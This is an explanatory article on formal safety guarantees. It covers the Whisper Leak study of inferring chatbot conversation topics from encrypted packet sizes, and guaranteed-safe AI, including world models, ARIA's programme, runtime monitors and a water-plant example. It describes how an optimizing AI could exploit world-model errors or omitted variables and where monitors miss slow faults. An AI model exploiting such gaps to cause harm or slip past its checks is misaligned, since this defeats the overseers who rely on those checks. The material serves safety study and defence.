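The guarantee has three numbered assumptions. The defence must already have switched to its protected mode for the prompt in question. Given the first delay, the later gaps must not depend on whether the cache contained a match. Finally, for any set of first delays, the probability of a delay in that set may differ by at most δ with and without a match.

From the last two assumptions, it follows that the probabilities for the whole sequence T also differ by at most δ. If a match is as likely as not, an observer who sees T can guess correctly with probability at most

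$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

With δ = 0.02, this is 51 percent. Measuring first delays would test the third assumption. But T contains only times, so the guarantee does not cover an observer who sees packet sizes on the network.

### Conversation topics in encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send their replies a few tokens at a time over an encrypted connection. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so someone on the network can tell from packet sizes roughly how long each piece is, and can also see when it arrives.

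McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to recognize the topic of a conversation. They collected encrypted traffic from 28 language models for 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and for up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of question, and scored each classifier by combining the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations it finds. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing scores about 50 percent.

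For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The lowest result was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models. Sizes were usually more informative than times. For Mistral's large model, for example, the best classifier scored 100 percent with sizes alone and 64 percent with times alone.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without a single false alarm. This projection is fragile. If r is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds and f is the share of unrelated ones that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

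$$\frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, one false alarm would have reduced this share from 100 to 19 percent at r = 0.2. They acknowledge that the figures are extrapolations. The study also covered only one topic and used single questions, although they expect longer conversations to reveal more.

A guarantee about a chatbot's output text does not address this leak, because it assumes that the observer sees the text, whereas here the text is part of the secret. The leak does not contradict the FIDES theorem, because Costa and colleagues explicitly excluded packet length.

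McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from some of them than other models did.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For most other models in the tests, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Dummy packets keep the reply fast but double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the current attack impractical, though better classifiers could change that.

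The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. All the researchers' measurements predate these fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a reply. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several did not respond.

None of the three defences makes two conversations look the same, so none would satisfy noninterference for an observer on the network. A provider could come much closer by sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate, which would leave only the total length of the reply visible. This would use more bandwidth and slow replies.

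## Listing omitted physical variables in an AI safety specification

The containment proof for PocketFlow covers only what an agent may do, but many safety requirements concern the consequences. An AI that runs the pumps in a water plant can burst a pipe even if it sends only permitted commands. Proving that it won't requires a mathematical model of how the plant responds, and that model leaves things out, just as a leakage model does.

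### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that attach a quantitative guarantee to an AI system. These approaches have three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the outside world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
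- The verifier establishes how far the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

In the formal version, a policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The world model m takes a state s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns π and m a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates. For example, φ could be the probability that the water pressure exceeds a limit within a day. If the verifier shows that this probability is at most 0.0001, and people have agreed to accept anything below 0.001, the system qualifies.

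The world model returns a set of distributions because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some events, such as what a town's residents will do tomorrow. The verifier then has to cover every distribution in the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that all effects relevant to the specification "should be modelled (and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated)". To over-approximate is to include everything that the real world might do, and usually more. If W(s, a) is the distribution that the real world follows, this means that for all s and a,

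$$W(s, a) \in m(s, a)$$

A larger set makes the guarantee stronger, but fewer AI systems pass. Leakage models involve the same trade-off.

A world model doesn't have to be complete. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the AI. To see when an omission is harmless, let z stand for everything that the model's state leaves out. The real behaviour of the modelled variables may depend on z, so we write it as W(s, z, a). The omission is harmless if two conditions hold. First, for every z that can occur,

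$$W(s, z, a) \in m(s, a)$$

The completeness assumption for a world model places two conditions on an omitted variable z. First, z must not make the modelled variables behave in a way the model rules out. Second, z must not itself cause any harm the specification was meant to prevent. Suppose the model of a water plant includes pressure but omits vibration. The first condition fails if vibration stops a pump and the pressure drops in a way the model rules out. The second fails if vibration slowly cracks a pipe while the pressure stays normal.

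Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If an AI sends one command a minute, an ε of one in 100,000 per command guarantees a 98.6 percent chance of no failure over a day, but only 0.5 percent over a year. Guaranteeing 99 percent over a year requires an ε of about one in 52 million. It is hard to see how anyone could justify such a small number for variables they haven't thought of.

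### Safeguarded AI, 2025–2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to keep a frontier AI contained in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its context of use. In April 2025, nine British teams were starting work on the applications part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

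In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* why he had cancelled the selection process for a machine-learning team that would have received £18 million. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications (those in which software controls physical processes) and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. The first-round projects could continue to their scheduled end.

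Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds a political reason for the change: international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding.

The programme has therefore moved away from physical environments that nobody designed and towards software and hardware, which people can describe much more completely. This postpones the large physical demonstrations that would have tested models of the physical world. The change is not evidence that such models fail, because ARIA did not give the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for it. Ammann still lists energy, transport, and water and wastewater operations among possible later applications.

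ARIA's call for the cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), claims that the possible attacks on a system are bounded, and in principle fully describable, if attackers can only send "bits through wires". A footnote excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA judges proposals partly on how clearly they state their remaining assumptions. It also planned to have an independent team attack each verified system for one week in every eight.

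The Hertzbleed attack shows that this boundary is hard to draw. The attacker only sends bits through wires and times the replies, but the leak comes from power consumption. The footnote leaves unclear whether the claim covers such an attack.

### From leakage model to world model

The parts of a leakage proof correspond roughly to the parts of a guaranteed-safe AI proof:

| Proof about a program's secrets | Proof about an AI's effects |
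|---|---|
| Program | the AI's policy |
| Secret input | the AI's choice of action |
| Leakage model: what the observer sees at each step | world model: what each action can change |
| Observer | everyone and everything the action can affect |
| Noninterference under the leakage model | safety specification relative to the world model |
| Contract satisfaction by the processor | the real environment behaves as the world model allows |
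| Completeness assumption: the observer sees nothing else | completeness assumption: no harm arises through anything else |

The correspondence is useful for finding assumptions, but three differences limit how much of the method carries over.

Noninterference can treat every difference between two runs as a failure because cryptographers are trying to prevent a flow of information. An AI controller must change the world to be useful, so its safety specification has to separate good effects from bad ones, which requires a judgment about each variable. Unlike an information leak, physical harm does not depend on an observer, since vibration can crack a pipe even if no one measures it.

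Noninterference still works for variables that the AI should not affect at all. In Goguen and Meseguer's definition, we can let G be the AI and require that deleting all of its commands leaves the variable z unchanged. Exact equality is usually too strict for physical quantities, so we can instead set a limit δ and require, for any two permitted sequences of commands a and a′,

$$|\,z(a) - z(a')\,| \le \delta$$

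For instance, an engineer might prove that the AI's choices can change a motor's temperature by at most 10 degrees. This bound can justify leaving temperature out of the world model.

The second difference is that a processor has a designer. Lau and colleagues could prove that Granite satisfies its contract because they had the complete circuit. Nobody has a design for a river, a town's water use or the inside of a 60-year-old pipe. Researchers can only test these systems, which is harder than testing a closed chip. Revizor can repeat a measurement on a chip from nearly the same state, but nobody can reset a town's water network. A failed test might also cause the harm it was meant to rule out.

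Some parts of an environment do have designers who can promise how they behave. A pump manufacturer can promise how its motor controller responds to commands, much as Arm promises that certain instructions have data-independent timing. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly allow one system to combine rigorous models of engineered parts with weaker models of people and society.

### Optimizers and unlisted physics

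The third difference is that an AI may search for the best action, and the search can favour the model's mistakes. A cryptographic library does not look for ways to leak its key. (Lampson's dishonest service program did, so his confinement problem is closer to this case.)

Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 pump settings and its world model is wrong about only one. The model overestimates how much electricity this setting saves and omits the damage it does to the pump. A random choice would land on that setting about once in 1,000 attempts, but an optimizer that always picks the largest predicted saving may choose it every time. An error rate measured during ordinary operation is therefore weak evidence about ε once an optimizer is in control.

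Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this tendency in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models. They also note that a model can contain enough information for its task but not enough for safety, since two situations may have the same expected reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, use the term "predictive safety illusion" for a wrong but confident prediction that makes a dangerous action look certified.

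Two older experiments show that a search process can use physical effects its designers never considered. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. His program loaded candidate designs onto a reconfigurable chip, scored how well each worked, and made new candidates from the best. The designs could use 100 of the chip's logic cells, but no clock.

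After several thousand generations, the circuit worked. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values, so those cells must have influenced the rest in some other way. The same design performed worse on a different part of the chip, and it worked reliably only over the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. A standard digital model of the chip, in which every cell is 0 or 1 and affects others only through wires, could not have predicted any of this.

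Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some of the circuits that scored well amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal, using the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna.

These cases are less alarming for guaranteed-safe AI than they may seem, because both experiments scored candidates on real hardware. An AI trained only inside a world model gets no reward for effects the model leaves out. It may still cause them by accident, or exploit an error in how the model represents the variables it includes. But if engineers keep training the AI on results from the real plant, it can learn to act through an omitted variable, as Thompson's circuit did.

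### Checking environment assumptions

Engineers already have several ways to state what they assume about an environment and check it while the system runs.

The simplest such list is an operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a self-driving car, it may specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a car with monitors that check these conditions and switch to a backup system when the conditions no longer hold. The backup has a smaller safety specification and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Such monitors cannot detect a problem with something that isn't on the list.

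ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks whether the real system behaves as its verified model predicts. One of their examples is a water tank. In simplified form, let x be the water level, c the height of the tank, and T the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any net inflow f with

$$f \le \frac{c - x}{T}$$

The tank can't overflow before the next decision, because the level after T seconds is at most x + (c − x) = c. This proof assumes that nothing except f changes the level. The monitor therefore measures the new level x′ after t seconds and checks that

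$$x' = x + f\,t \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le t \le T$$

Suppose the tank is 100 cm high, the level is 80 cm and T is 10 seconds, so the controller may raise the level by at most 2 cm per second. It issues a command for 1 cm per second, but after 10 seconds the sensor shows 87 cm instead of 90, and the monitor raises an alarm. The cause may be an unlisted leak, which the monitor detects because the leak changes a variable in the model. A second monitor checks each command before it takes effect and would block a request for 3 cm per second. ModelPlex derives these checks from the model with a proof, so a step passes only if the model permits it.

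Sensors are never exact, so engineers have to allow some tolerance. If they accept errors of 1 cm, a leak of 0.02 cm per second passes every check because it lowers the level by only 0.2 cm in 10 seconds. Over an hour, however, the tank loses 72 cm of water. The monitor also can't detect an omitted variable that doesn't affect the water level. It compares prediction and measurement only after the controller has acted, which is too late if a single step can cause serious harm.

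Both methods require someone to write down the assumptions first. In 2019, Sanjit Seshia proposed introspective environment modelling for cases in which designers cannot predict which people and objects a system will encounter. An algorithm analyses the system and its specification and looks for a condition Ψ on the environment such that

$$\text{environment satisfies } \Psi \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{system satisfies its specification}$$

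The system must also be able to monitor the condition efficiently with its own sensors. The method can reveal assumptions that designers overlooked, as the Granite proof did, but Seshia described a solution only for a simplified version of the problem. The method can't produce a useful check for a variable that no sensor responds to, and it finds only assumptions that matter for the given specification. If the specification doesn't cover cracked pipes, the algorithm need not produce a condition about vibration.

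An alarm helps only if the system has a safe response. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car. Likewise, stopping every pump in a water plant may leave a town without water. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode.

### Assumptions for an invented water plant

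In this invented example, an AI sets the speeds of three pumps at a water plant once a minute and tries to use as little electricity as possible. The verifier has proved that, for any demand between 50 and 400 litres per second, the average outlet pressure in every minute stays between 3 and 6 bar and the water contains between 0.2 and 1 milligram of chlorine per litre. The world model includes pressure, flow, chlorine and the level of a storage tank.

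Vibration, electrical load and command timing are not in the model, and each can cause harm.

A pump that turns 1,470 times a minute shakes the attached pipe 24.5 times a second. If this is close to the pipe's natural frequency, the vibration builds up and may crack the pipe after some weeks. The AI might run the pump at this speed most of the time because that speed is the most efficient. Human operators may have avoided that speed because of the noise, so the plant's records would contain no warning.

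The power that a pump needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If each pump uses 100 kilowatts at 1,200 revolutions per minute, the three together need about

$$3 \times 100 \times \left(\frac{1600}{1200}\right)^3 \approx 711 \text{ kilowatts}$$

at 1,600. A circuit breaker rated for 600 kilowatts may then cut the power to all three pumps, and the pressure collapses. The proof did not cover this because the world model assumes that pumps run at whatever speed the AI requests.

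Timing matters because a sudden change in the speed of the water sends a pressure wave through the pipes. Its size is

$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v$$

where ρ is the density of water, c is now the speed of the wave, and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second and a change of 0.5 metres per second, the pressure jumps by 600,000 pascals, or 6 bar. This could happen if a network fault delays one command and delivers it together with the next, even though each is harmless on its own. The wave passes within seconds and hardly affects the one-minute average. It escapes the proof for the same reason that glitches within a clock cycle escape a proof about whole cycles.

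A specification for this plant could include the following table. "Bounded" means that the world model leaves out the details but someone has justified a limit.

| Variable | Status | What the proof assumes | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet pressure, average per minute | modelled | the equations predict it within 0.2 bar | compare prediction and measurement every minute |
| Chlorine | modelled | it decays at the modelled rate | two independent sensors |
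| Customer demand | bounded | 50 to 400 litres per second, in any pattern | flow meter; a backup controller takes over outside this range |
| Command timing | bounded | pump speeds change by at most 10 revolutions per minute each second | limiter in the pump controller, which also discards late commands |
| Electrical load | bounded | at most 550 kilowatts | power meter; limiter that the AI can't change |
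| Vibration at the pumps | bounded | no pump stays between 1,410 and 1,530 revolutions per minute | speed log; vibration sensors |
| Sabotage and damage from digging | excluded by name | neither occurs | site security and the maintenance team, not the AI's operator |
| Sediment in the pipes | covered only by the completeness assumption | changes in flow do not stir it up | nobody checks it yet |
| Everything else | covered only by the completeness assumption | it causes no relevant harm | incident reports; tests with extra sensors |

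The limiters turn assumptions about the environment into requirements for a device, which its manufacturer can test or prove to work. But they also change the plant. If the power limiter slows a pump that the AI was trying to speed up, the pressure may fall below 3 bar. The engineers therefore have to add the limiters to the world model and repeat the proof.

Omitting sediment is harder to justify. Deposits may have lain undisturbed for years because human operators rarely changed the pump speeds. An AI that adjusts the speeds every minute might stir up the deposits and discolour the water without affecting pressure or chlorine, so experience from before the AI was installed is weak evidence that sediment can be left out. Listing the omission lets a regulator ask about sediment specifically, though it doesn't make the plant safer by itself.

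The last row covers variables that nobody has thought of, so engineers can't fill it in just by writing the table more carefully. A version of relational testing could help. The engineers find two pump settings that the world model treats as equivalent, such as two combinations of pumps that produce the same flow and pressure. They run the plant with each and measure as many other quantities as they can, including sound, heat, electric current and the cloudiness of the water. A repeatable difference reveals an effect of the AI's choices that the model omits. In a test of a leakage contract, such a difference would already be a violation, but here someone still has to decide whether it is harmful. The test can find only effects that the extra sensors detect.

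### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to other safety-critical industries, where a developer has to state all the premises behind a risk estimate so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good argument for tables like the one above, but it does not show that anyone can make such a table complete.

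*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes a more ambitious approach. Engineers would start with simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these devices into larger systems whose proofs rest on the proofs of the parts. This reduces the number of omitted variables because the model includes the underlying physics. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, concede that the computations would be immense. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that such a model would not contain.

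Seshia and colleagues favour specifications for whole systems. Nobody can define formally what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in every image, but engineers can define a minimum distance between a car and any person. The system-level specification is therefore easier to write, but the world model still has to describe how the car's sensors can fail.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the most detailed criticism, mainly that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the resulting guarantee covered only errors in the code, not a broken transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. If these estimates are right,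 perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent.

He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the required biology is far beyond the state of the art, although he supports using AI to write verified software.

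A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposals address a narrower question, since proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues give this narrow example, but elsewhere they propose rejecting any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection is strong against the broad version but largely doesn't apply to the narrow one.

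Dickson also overstates his case when he writes that supporters mostly expect failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition explicitly allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. But that bound is still relative to the world model, so it does not answer his point about symbols.

Another reply is that AI should help with the modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that someone can model accurately. Thompson's experiment suggests a gap in this argument, because his evolutionary search exploited the physics of a chip by trial and error, without a model of it. The argument is more convincing for an AI whose plan has to work the first time than for one that can make thousands of small attempts. Even then, an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give its overseers a model they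 can read and check.

AI has made proofs about software easier to produce. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about the modelling, which these figures do not measure. Ammann sees a similar difficulty. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine carefully.

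Dickson's last objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Someone who receives a DNA synthesizer with a proof can't easily confirm that every wire matches the design, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the system at all. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems will require continuous inspections. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions. So someone has to visit the water plant regularly to confirm that the limiters are still connected and the sensors are still in the positions listed in the table.
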